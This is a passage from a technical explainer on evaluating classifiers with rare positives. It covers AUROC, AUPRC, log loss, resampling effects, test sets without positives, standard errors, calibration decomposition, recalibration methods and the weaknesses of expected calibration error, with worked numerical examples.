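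McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for showing performance but don't say that its area is better for choosing models. The claim still appears in *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, which calls AUROC potentially misleading under severe imbalance and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support preferring AUPRC.

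McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC if nobody knows how the model will be used or if missed positives are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC for tasks such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives cost the most and fairness between groups isn't a concern. These criteria are a better basis for the choice than how rare positives are, because rarity doesn't determine whether the highest-scored cases matter most.

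#### A high AUROC with low recall

In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026), Ventura, Andrade and colleagues blame AUROC for a problem with the threshold. They used records of 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19, of whom 9.5% needed dialysis. Their dialysis model had an AUROC of 0.928 but a recall of only 0.372 at a threshold of 0.5. They conclude that AUROC can hide poor performance on the rare class.

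Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised recall to 0.701 and reduced precision only from 0.539 to 0.449. This suggests that the model had ranked many of the missed patients fairly high, and that the 0.5 threshold was the main reason they were missed. The study still gives good reason to report precision and recall alongside AUROC.

Ventura and colleagues also tried a method of discarding negatives that cut the death model's F1 from 0.721 to 0.345. AUROC also reflected the damage, falling from 0.945 to 0.809. They call this drop modest, but it means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 5.5% to 19.1%.

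### How class weights change probabilities

Developers often respond to a rare class by giving positives more weight in the training loss. If a positive counts $w$ times as much as a negative, the expected log loss for a case with true probability $q$ is

$$-w\,q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

The weight therefore multiplies the odds, $q/(1-q)$, by $w$. At a 2% base rate, the two classes count equally when the weight is 49. A model trained with this weight will predict 0.50 for a case whose true probability is 0.02, 0.95 for the calibrated model's high group, and 0.29 for its low group. These probabilities would be correct if half of all cases were positive.

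Duplicating positives until the classes are equal, or discarding negatives at random, has the same effect in expectation as weighting the classes to balance them. The ideal probabilities stay in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted model flags the cases whose true probability is above 0.02, which are the same cases an unweighted model flags at a threshold of 0.02.

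If the old and new base rates are known, a formula converts the probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

For a model trained on equal classes, the odds of a positive change from 1 to 0.02/0.98, so a predicted probability of 0.50 becomes 0.02. The formula works only if the new positives look like the old positives and the new negatives look like the old negatives. If they don't, or if nobody knows the new base rate, the developer needs new cases with known outcomes to fit a recalibration curve.

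The same formula can correct a model's probabilities for a new population. Suppose a hospital with a base rate of 0.2% uses the calibrated model without adjusting its probabilities. The model's log loss there is 0.0236, worse than the 0.0144 from predicting 0.2% for everyone. After the correction, a predicted probability of 0.30 becomes 0.04 and the log loss falls to 0.0115. AUROC stays at 0.786.

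Weights cause a further problem if the developer also uses them in the headline metric. When both classes count equally, the calibrated model has a log loss of 1.33 and the overconfident model 1.45, but a model that gives every case a probability of 0.50 does better than both, at 0.693. Unweighted log loss is strictly proper for the real population, but this weighted version favours probabilities that are far too high for it. The exception is when someone has removed negatives from the test set to save labelling costs. Weighting the remaining negatives to restore their original share then makes the log loss appropriate for the real population again.

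### Evidence on oversampling and undersampling

Researchers have tested three common ways of balancing training data. Random oversampling duplicates positives, and random undersampling discards negatives. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced only the training data and kept the original base rates for testing. None of the methods reliably improved AUROC, which typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, a large increase for rare outcomes.

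Results from one of their datasets closely match the odds formula. Among 4,407 patients with chest pain, 11.1% had obstructed coronary arteries. Oversampling left the AUROC of a logistic regression at 0.76 but raised its Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the 0.099 from predicting 11.1% for everyone. The formula implies that the oversampled model's log-odds need a correction of $\ln(0.111/0.889) = -2.08$. Andersen and colleagues estimated this correction with the calibration intercept and also got −2.08.

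Undersampling raised AUROC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. But the model's AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues didn't test whether recalibration would have corrected the probabilities while keeping the higher AUROC.

Their results agree with two simulation studies they summarise. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that balancing the classes made logistic regressions strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome without improving discrimination, and that lowering the threshold increased recall just as much. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended this to several machine learning methods and found that standard recalibration couldn't fully correct the miscalibration.

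Evidence from outside medicine is more favourable to balancing, but mostly for weaker models. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested five oversampling methods with seven types of classifier on 73 datasets. Every method lowered log loss on the positives but raised it on the negatives and overall. With settings chosen on separate validation data, oversampling improved AUROC for the weaker classifiers but not for XGBoost or CatBoost, two of the strongest. It improved F1 for every classifier at a threshold of 0.5, but most of that benefit disappeared once the threshold was tuned.

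How much resampling harms calibration depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive. SMOTE raised the average calibration error by only 0.009, and Liu considers its gains in discrimination usually worth that increase. Undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most imbalanced dataset. Liu attributes this largely to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but the odds formula corrected the error, which suggests that the shifted base rate was also an important cause.

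The formula didn't work for SMOTE, because artificial positives change what the positive class looks like as well as how common it is. Liu found that recalibration on real outcomes did work, though it lowered AUROC by 0.002. Carriero and colleagues' finding was less favorable, so a developer who uses SMOTE should check the recalibrated probabilities on data with the original base rate.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of SMOTE's uses and harms, found worse calibration after oversampling in 9 of the 14 studies that made the comparison. It reports strong evidence that oversampling leads to overestimated risks. The survey also cites TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, under which researchers who correct for class imbalance should explain why and how they did it and report any recalibration afterwards.

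## Test sets with few positives or none

When positives are rare, a small test set may not contain any. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 100 cases has no positives 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ is 0.133), and a sample of 50 has none 36% of the time. AUROC is then undefined, because it is an average over positive-negative pairs and there are none. Prati and Johari write it as an average, over the positives, of the share of negatives that score lower. This is also undefined unless the test set has at least one positive to average over and at least one negative to calculate the share from.

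A test set of 1,000 cases will almost certainly contain positives, but evaluators often divide it into smaller groups that may not. In *cross-validation*, a developer splits the data into, say, ten *folds* and tests each fold with a model trained on the other nine. If 1,000 cases with 20 positives are split at random into ten folds, there is a 78% chance that at least one fold has no positives. The problem also arises when an evaluator calculates AUROC for each subgroup of patients or each user of a device. It can occur at any base rate if all the outcomes in a group are the same, for instance when a classifier predicts which attempts at a task will succeed and the system always passes or always fails that task.

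scikit-learn's AUROC function used to stop with an error on such data. According to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024), it now returns "nan" (not a number) with a warning, and the notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no further change. An average that includes a single nan is itself nan, so a developer who averages ten folds gets no result until they decide what to do about the empty one.

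### Dropping groups, filling in values and pooling

The simplest response is to leave out every group with only one class, but this changes the population that the average describes. Suppose 1,000 users have 50 cases each, at a base rate of 2%. About 364 users will have no positives. Leaving them out removes 18,200 negatives and raises the base rate among the remaining cases to 3.1%. False alarms on the excluded users no longer count against a model. If risk varies between users, those who remain will also tend to be at higher risk.

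One task in *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on phone and watch recordings from 11,894 people, is to forecast whether a person will be asleep or doing one of ten kinds of workout in each hour of the next day. The benchmark pools each person's forecast hours, calculates one AUROC per person and activity, and excludes the person from that activity if the hours are all positive or all negative. The yoga score is therefore an average over people who recorded some yoga, and repeatedly predicting yoga for people who never do any doesn't lower a model's score. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell when someone who does yoga will next do it, but not if an app will use the forecasts to send yoga reminders to everyone.

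The exclusions at least treat all models alike, because they depend only on what people did. Excluding the hours a model failed to forecast would be worse, because each model would then be tested only on the hours it had forecast. Schuetz and colleagues avoid this by replacing a missing forecast with the value from the same hour of the previous day.

They also checked the effect of dropping whole tasks. Their benchmark includes predicting 32 health and behaviour outcomes, and four of the conditions, including heart failure, affected fewer than 2% of people in the test set. Leaving out those four didn't change the order of the models and moved their overall skill scores by at most 0.9 percentage points. This is reassuring about the ranking, but four tasks out of 32 have limited influence on an average, and the check doesn't show which model is best at finding heart failure.

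A developer can instead assign a value to one-class groups. The *skfp.metrics.auroc_score* function in scikit-fingerprints, a library for machine learning on molecules, lets the user choose the value because one-class data "can easily happen for cross-validation in imbalanced problems". An obvious choice is 0.5, the expected AUROC of uninformative scores. If a model's AUROC is 0.80 wherever it can be calculated and the base rate is 2%, filling in 0.5 lowers the average to 0.76 for groups of 100 cases and to 0.69 for groups of 50. The average therefore depends on the base rate and the size of the groups. Since every model gets the same value for the same groups, the models rank in the same order as they would if those groups were dropped, but the gaps between them are smaller.

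In cross-validation, *stratified* folds avoid the problem by giving each fold the same share of positives. With 20 positives and ten folds, each fold gets two. AUROC is then defined in every fold, but it is still imprecise. Stratification requires at least as many positives as folds, and it doesn't help with subgroups or individual users, because the evaluator can't move positives from one person to another.

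Calculating one AUROC across all the groups uses every case, but it adds pairs in which the positive and the negative come from different groups. A model can then raise its AUROC by telling the groups apart. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, with 100 positives at the first and none at the second. A model gives everyone at the first hospital a probability of 0.10 and everyone at the second 0.001. It can't distinguish any two patients at the same hospital, so its AUROC is 0.50 at the first hospital and undefined at the second. Its pooled AUROC is 0.76. As with Tafvizi and colleagues' three groups, the pooled figure is the right one only if all the patients are in a single queue.

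Pooling can also lower the AUROC. In Prati and Johari's toy example, the AUROCs for the three labels average 0.72, but a single AUROC over all 12 scores is 0.60. This is mainly because the model gives one label high scores for every case, including cases without that label.

Pooled cross-validation can distort AUROC even for a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a developer tests the constant model by leaving out one case at a time and predicting the base rate of the other 999. The prediction is 19/999, or 0.0190, when the omitted case is positive and 20/999, or 0.0200, when it is negative. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.50. The log loss barely changes, from 0.0980 to 0.0991.

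Pooling pairs is safer than pooling scores. The evaluator counts the correctly ordered pairs within each group, adds up the counts, and divides by the total number of within-group pairs. In the two-hospital example this gives 0.50. A group with one class contributes no pairs, so it still doesn't affect the result, and groups with many positives have more influence than they would in a simple average.

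### Log loss without positives

Log loss is still defined when a group contains only one class, because each case has its own loss. With no positives, it is the average of $-\ln(1-p)$, which falls as the predicted probabilities fall and reaches zero when they are all zero. It can't measure discrimination in such a group, because there are no positives to distinguish from the negatives, but it provides a little information about calibration. For example, a hundred cases without a positive are strong evidence against a true rate of 10% but are quite compatible with 2%.

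Log loss on one small group can therefore be lower for the worse model. Suppose the true probability is 0.02 for every case, and one model predicts 0.02 while another predicts 0.001. In a group of 50 cases without positives, the second model's total loss is lower by 0.96. In a group with one positive, it is higher by 2.1, which is also the average difference over all groups of 50. The evaluator should keep the groups without positives, because the second model's advantage there is part of a fair total. Dropping them would raise the base rate to 3.1%, as in the example of the 1,000 users, and the best constant prediction would then be 3.1% instead of the true 2%.

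Software can cause this mistake. scikit-learn's *log_loss* describes the metric as "only defined for two or more labels", and the function infers the possible labels from the test data unless the user lists them. If the user hasn't listed them and the test data contains only one label, the code in scikit-learn's *sklearn/metrics/_classification.py* raises an error. A script that skips any fold with an error would discard these single-label folds, which should be kept. Listing both classes prevents the error.

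Missing classes will come up more often in log-loss calculations, because from version 1.11 scikit-learn's cross-validated logistic regression will by default choose among settings by log loss instead of accuracy. The 1.9 release notes call log loss "a much better default" because logistic regression already minimises it in training. Version 1.9 also improved how the procedure handles folds that lack a class.

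### When a positive gets a probability of zero

A single positive with a predicted probability of zero makes the average log loss infinite. Some models, such as decision trees, easily produce zeros. A decision tree predicts the share of positives among the training cases in the branch where a new case ends up, so it predicts zero if that branch contains no training positives.

Most software prevents this by *clipping*, which raises any probability below a small floor to the floor and lowers any that is too close to 1. The floor then determines the largest penalty a single prediction can receive. The scikit-learn 1.0 reference page, *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, gives a default floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which users could change. mlr-org's *classif logloss* (2024), from a library for the statistical language R, gives the same default. scikit-learn removed the option in version 1.5, and its floor is now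 the machine precision of the number format in which the probabilities are stored. Machine precision is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent.

Suppose the calibrated model gives one of its 8 low-scoring positives a probability of zero instead of 0.0083, with everything else unchanged. Its log loss depends on the floor as follows:

| Floor | Where it applies | Loss on the one case | Model's log loss |
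|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | scikit-learn, double precision | 36.0 | 0.1020 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | mlr-org's default | 34.5 | 0.1005 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | scikit-learn, single precision | 15.9 | 0.0819 |
| 0.00098 | scikit-learn, half precision | 6.9 | 0.0728 |

The constant model's log loss is 0.0980 with any of these floors. This is lower than the altered model's log loss with the first two floors and higher with the last two. Saving the same predictions in single instead of double precision can therefore reverse the ranking.

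Log loss remains proper after clipping, but it is no longer strictly proper for probabilities below the floor. If the true probability is above the floor, reporting it still gives the lowest expected loss. If it is below the floor, every report between zero and the floor gets the same expected loss, and no other report does better. A high floor limits how much one case can add to the loss, but it also hides real differences in risk. With a floor of 0.01, a model would get no credit for correctly separating risks of one in a thousand from risks of one in a million.

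A better solution is for the developer to remove the zeros before the test by *smoothing* the probabilities. *Laplace smoothing* adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each branch of a decision tree. A branch with no positives among 5 training cases then predicts 1/7, or 0.14. That is seven times the base rate of 2%, so for rare positives it is better to add imaginary cases that are positive at the base rate. Adding ten such cases, which count as 0.2 positives, gives 0.2/15, or 0.013. A branch with no positives among 500 training cases would get 0.2/510, or 0.0004. This prediction is lower because there is more evidence that positives are rare in that branch, whereas clipping would give both branches the same probability.

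If the developer can't change the model, they can instead mix its predictions with the base rate. Taking 99% of the model's probability and 1% of the base rate makes the lowest possible prediction 0.0002, which limits the loss on any positive to 8.5. The developer should choose the amount of smoothing on separate data, because choosing it on the test set would use the test outcomes to improve the score. Users then receive the same smoothed probabilities that the evaluator scored. With clipping, the evaluator scores probabilities that the model never produced, so anyone who clips should use one published floor for all models and report how many predictions it changed.

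AUROC can need a floor too. Schuetz and colleagues convert it to an error, 1 − AUROC, and divide each model's error by that of a simple baseline. They combine these ratios across people with a geometric mean, so one perfect ranking would make the mean zero. For someone with only one hour of yoga in the test data, a model gets a perfect score just by ranking that hour first. To avoid zeros, they set the minimum error at 0.005. If the baseline's AUROC is 0.90, a perfect ranking then gives a ratio of 0.05, whereas a floor of 0.001 would give 0.01.

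### The standard error of AUROC

A test set with a few positives makes AUROC defined but imprecise. In the same 1982 paper that explains the pair-counting method, Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from one test set to another. With an AUROC of $A$, $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

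$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The two expressions assume that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, so the formula can be used when only the AUROC and the class sizes are known.

For an AUROC of 0.80 with 20 positives and 980 negatives, the three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 0.51 and 69.62. Dividing their sum by 19,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.060. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92, so the model could be mediocre or very good.

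The third term is by far the largest, and dividing it by $n_+n_-$ leaves roughly $(Q_2-A^2)/n_+$. The standard error therefore depends almost entirely on the number of positives. With 98,000 negatives instead of 980, it would still be 0.060. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 180 positives, or 9,000 cases at a 2% base rate. In one of the stratified folds with two positives and 98 negatives, the standard error is 0.19.

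In Prati and Johari's version, AUROC is the average, over the positives, of the percentage of negatives each one outranks, with ties counting as half. For the calibrated model, 12 positives outrank 98.6% of the negatives and 8 outrank 48.6%. These 20 percentages have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and dividing by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 0.056, close to the formula's 0.061. More negatives would make each percentage more exact, but the average would still be over only 20 of them.

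Standard errors estimated from the data can be far too small when positives are few. The broad model puts all 20 positives in its high group, so each outranks the same 85.7% of the negatives. Only the negatives contribute variation, so the estimated standard error is 0.007, compared with 0.053 from the formula. But if the model put only 90% of positives in its high group on average, it would still put all 20 there in 12% of test sets. Its true AUROC would then be 0.81, nearly seven of the smaller standard errors below the observed 0.857.

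### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models share a test set, their scores tend to rise and fall together, because the same hard cases worsen both. The t-test on per-case differences in log loss removes much of this shared variation. The constant model's log loss has a standard error of 0.017, and the calibrated model's has a standard error of 0.014. If these came from separate test sets, the calibrated model's lead of 0.0273 would have a standard error of 0.022 and could easily be chance. Pairing reduces that standard error to 0.0098, which makes the lead 2.8 standard errors.

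That lead still depends on very few cases. The 12 positives in the high group make up 90% of the sum of squared differences, so the comparison is about as reliable as one based on a dozen cases. A single prediction of one in a million for a low-scoring positive would erase a third of the lead and raise the standard error to 0.0139. The remaining lead would be 1.3 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. An evaluator can check this by repeating the comparison without the most influential case. If the conclusion changes, the test set is too small to support it, even if the single error is a reason to worry about the model.

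Negatives matter more when the models differ in calibration. The overconfident model's log loss exceeds the calibrated model's by 0.051, with a standard error of 0.012, and its 28 false alarms make up about two thirds of the squared differences. Log loss can therefore show that a model is overconfident even when the test set has only 20 positives. These two models have the same AUROC, but AUROC gives stronger evidence than log loss that the calibrated model beats the constant one. The AUROC gap between those models is 0.286, or about five standard errors, while the log loss gap is 2.8 standard errors.

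A paired comparison of AUROCs uses the percentage of negatives that each positive outranks under each model, plus a small variance term for the negatives. This is essentially DeLong's method, the standard test for two AUROCs measured on the same cases. The broad model's AUROC is 0.071 higher than the calibrated model's, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.057, so twenty positives are too few to show which model ranks better overall.

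These tests assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when a few cases dominate it. The *bootstrap* avoids this assumption by drawing many new test sets from the original, with replacement, and recalculating the metric each time. Using the same draws for every model keeps the comparison paired. But if a test set has 2 positives among 100 cases, 13% of the draws will contain no positives, and AUROC will again be undefined. Drawing the positives and negatives separately prevents this, but it leaves out uncertainty about the base rate, which matters for log loss.

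If several cases come from one person, the evaluator should resample people rather than cases, because one person's outcomes tend to be alike. Schuetz and colleagues did this 1,000 times for the 827 people in their forecasting test. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, had 59% less error than the baseline in predicting sleep, with a 95% interval from 56% to 62%. For cardio workouts the reduction was 40%, but the interval ran from −14% to 70%, probably because few people in the test recorded any workouts of this kind.

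## Whether the size of a predicted probability should count

The calibrated and overconfident models put the 1,000 invented cases in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The overconfident model has the worst log loss, worse even than the constant model's, because its probabilities are too extreme. People who favour AUROC see this as a scaling error that a developer can correct later, but those who favour log loss object that users act on the probabilities they see, corrected or not.

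### Splitting log loss into three parts

An exact formula shows how much of a model's log loss comes from wrong probabilities. Let $c_i$ be the share of positives among all cases with the same score as case $i$, let $\pi$ be the base rate, and write $D(a\,\|\,b)$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a true probability $a$ to a reported probability $b$. Then

$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{H(\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D(c_i\,\|\,\pi)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D(c_i\,\|\,p_i)}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

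*Uncertainty* is the entropy of the base rate. It equals the constant model's log loss and is the same for every model on a given test set. *Resolution* measures how far the observed shares in the groups a model forms differ from the base rate, so higher is better. *Miscalibration* measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed shares. Murphy published the original decomposition, for the Brier score, in 1973. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives it for any proper score.

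| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0980 | 0 | 0 | 0.0980 |
| Calibrated | 0.0980 | 0.0273 | 0 | 0.0707 |
| Overconfident | 0.0980 | 0.0273 | 0.0513 | 0.1220 |

For the overconfident model, the log loss is 0.0980 − 0.0273 + 0.0513 = 0.1220. Its predictions carry exactly as much information about the cases as the calibrated model's, which lowers the loss by 0.0273, but its miscalibration raises the loss by 0.0513, nearly twice as much.

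Real forecasts can change rank for the same reason. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, when flares of the relevant size occurred on about 30% of occasions. Forecasts from Belgium's Royal Observatory had a log loss of 0.515, and those from Trinity College Dublin had 0.587. The two had almost the same resolution, so miscalibration accounts for 0.065 of the 0.072 gap.

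In the same study, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193 (lower is better). Removing the miscalibration term reverses the order, with the Korean agency at 0.177 and Dublin at 0.159. Someone who planned to correct the probabilities before using them would therefore have picked the wrong forecaster by comparing the raw scores.

### How recalibration works

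The flare forecasts illustrate the best argument for ignoring miscalibration in a headline metric. If miscalibration is easy to fix, it shouldn't decide which model wins, since a model with less information about the cases might win. Even Ferrer and Ramos (2024), who want proper scores as the standard, say in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that developers can improve a miscalibrated system very easily. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can reduce only the third term of the formula.

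Three methods are common. Each needs labelled cases that the developer didn't use to train the model.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the model's own scores:

1. Convert each predicted probability $p$ to its log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Find the numbers $a$ and $b$ for which the probabilities $\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$ have the lowest log loss on the labelled cases.
3. Use the same $a$ and $b$ to convert the scores of new cases.

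The overconfident model's two scores, 0.90 and 0.001, have log-odds of 2.20 and −6.91. On the invented test set, the best fit is $a = -1.80$ and $b = 0.43$. The new log-odds are −0.85 and −4.78, which correspond to the calibrated model's probabilities, 0.30 and 0.0083.

*Temperature scaling* keeps $a$ at zero and fits only $b$. Developers usually describe it as dividing the log-odds by a *temperature*, $1/b$. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists its advantages: it works for any number of classes, leaves accuracy unchanged and rarely overfits. But it can't move a prediction across 0.5, because a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. The best temperature for the overconfident model is 1.65, which lowers a prediction of 0.90 only to 0.79.

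*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. The usual procedure, the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm*, sorts the labelled cases from lowest score to highest and starts with each case's outcome, 0 or 1, as its probability. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two groups and assigns them their average outcome, repeating this until the probabilities are in order. For five cases with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, it merges the middle three and returns 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1. Cases with the same score start as one group, so the overconfident model starts with two groups, whose shares of positives are 0.0083 and 0.30. These are already in order, so the algorithm leaves them unchanged.

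The table also includes *intercept recalibration*, which fits only $a$.

| Repair of the overconfident model | High group | Low group | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.1220 |
| Intercept only | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.1007 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.79 | 0.015 | 0.0946 |
| Platt scaling | 0.30 | 0.0083 | 0.0707 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.0083 | 0.0707 |

After intercept recalibration, the probabilities add up to 20 expected positives, which is the correct number, but the log loss is still worse than the constant model's. Temperature scaling removes only about half of the miscalibration. Platt scaling corrects this model's calibration perfectly because two parameters can always fit two distinct scores. With many distinct scores, Platt scaling can leave errors that isotonic regression, which is more flexible, would remove given enough data.

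### How many labelled positives a repair needs

These repairs used the outcomes of all 1,000 test cases, including the 20 positives. A hospital that wants to repair the overconfident model needs its own labelled cases. If it labels 100, there is a 45% chance that they include no positives from the model's low group. With 500, the chance falls to 2%. Without any positives from that group, both Platt scaling and isotonic regression would give the group a probability of zero, and the first positive in it would then make the log loss infinite.

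Once there are enough positives, fitting the repair's two parameters on $n$ cases adds only roughly $1/n$ to the expected log loss, because the estimates are slightly off. For 1,000 cases that is 0.001, compared with the 0.0513 that the repair removes. If the model was already calibrated, the repair just raises the expected log loss by about 0.001.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) found the same pattern in a pre-registered simulation. Because the simulation set every patient's true risk, Ebrahim could measure the average gap between predicted and true risks directly. The study covered base rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and tested recalibration on 100 or 500 patients from the target population.

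When fitted on 500 patients, Platt scaling helped substantially only if the original model was poor. It cut the average gap from 0.019 to 0.008 for a logistic regression developed on 200 patients at a 3% base rate, but widened the gap by 0.004 to 0.011 for most models developed on 3,000 patients. When fitted on 100 patients, every method worsened models developed on 500 patients. In one case at a 10% base rate, Platt scaling raised the gap from 0.015 to 0.035. Isotonic regression did worst whether it was fitted on 100 or 500 patients.

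Isotonic regression is risky for log loss when positives are few. Suppose no two cases have the same score, and the labelled set and the test set each hold 20 positives. Isotonic regression gives a probability of zero to nearly every case that scores below the lowest labelled positive. The lowest-scoring of the 40 positives is equally likely to be in either set, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one test positive gets a probability of zero.

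Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *MedJev*, where they used a language model to predict deaths in hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.926, but its average predicted risk was 31%, when 2.6% of patients died. With only 50 labelled admissions, Platt scaling cut the *expected calibration error*, an average gap between predicted and observed rates, from 0.286 to about 0.03.

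Fifty admissions would include about one death, which is very little data for fitting two parameters. Predicting zero risk for everyone would have given an error of 0.026, so the result shows only that the repair lowered the predictions to roughly the right level. The best error Lee and colleagues report is 0.007. In their abstract, they attribute it to 50 to 200 labels, but the lowest error on any of their yes-or-no tasks with 200 labels was 0.014, so reaching 0.007 probably took more than 200.

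Labelled positives used to fit a correction are also unavailable for anything else. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a system that needed them to fit a correction, set a threshold and test the result. Setting the threshold required at least nine positives, but the 31 cases reserved for it contained only about seven on average. Reserving 40 cases still left a 40% chance of having too few positives, and it left fewer cases for the test. Positives made up almost a quarter of the cases in this example. At a 2% base rate, it would take 450 cases to get nine positives on average.

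### When the scores shift

A repair can also stop working when a model moves to a new population. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023; published as a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) shows how AUROC can hide the problem. It gives a constructed example in which a model's scores have very different distributions in the validation and test data, but the two ROC curves are identical. A threshold that balances the two kinds of error well on the validation data can then fail on the test data. The comment contains no patient data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

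Suppose a hospital uses the calibrated model with a threshold of 0.10, at which it finds 60% of positives. At a second hospital, a different scanner makes every score one-fifth as large, so the high group now gets 0.06 and the model flags nobody. The AUROC is still 0.786, but log loss rises from 0.0707 to 0.0883. A team that always checks the 40 highest scores would notice no difference.

Roberts and colleagues suggest reporting how much recall and the false positive rate change between two datasets, averaged over all thresholds. Like log loss, this requires known outcomes from the second dataset. Without them, the second hospital could still see that its predicted probabilities add up to 4 positives per 1,000 cases, compared with 20 at the first hospital. But it couldn't tell whether the scores had shifted or the disease was rarer there. If only the base rate has changed, and the hospital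 knows the new one, the odds formula corrects the probabilities without any labelled cases.

Ebrahim also tested models on real patients whose base rate differed from that of the development data, and none of the models stayed calibrated. In one dataset, 4.9% of the development patients had the outcome, compared with 19% of the new ones. Platt scaling on 500 new patients cut the estimated gap between predicted and observed risks from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033, and using 100 patients helped less. The 500 patients would have included about 95 positives. At a 2% base rate, a hospital would have to label about 4,750 patients to get as many.

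A correction fitted on one dataset may worsen calibration on another. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature on medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, where the expected calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

This evidence weakens the claim that miscalibration is always easy to repair, but it also limits what log loss can show. If every hospital has to recalibrate a model on its own patients, the miscalibration a developer measures on one test set is a poor guide to the miscalibration other hospitals will see. Resolution may be a better guide for hospitals with enough positives to recalibrate. For a hospital that will use the model as delivered, the full log loss on its own patients is the relevant metric.

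### Why expected calibration error is no substitute

Some researchers report ranking and calibration separately, with expected calibration error (ECE) as the second number. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into $B$ bins, often of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the share of positives in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\bar p_b - \bar y_b\,\big|$$

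Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their mean predicted probability and $\bar y_b$ is their share of positives. With ten equal bins, the overconfident model's ECE is 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.0073 = 0.031, and the calibrated and constant models both have an ECE of zero. A model that gives every case a probability of zero has an ECE of 0.020, which is better than the overconfident model's, even though it identifies no positives.

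ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. When positives are rare, most predictions are small, and equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the same bin. Suppose a model gives 500 cases a probability of 0.03 and another 500 a probability of 0.01, but the first group has 5 positives and the second has 15. The model ranks cases worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37. Yet if both groups fall into a bin from 0 to 0.1, the ECE is zero, because the mean prediction and the share of positives in that bin are both 2%. Narrower bins that separate the groups give an ECE of 0.02.

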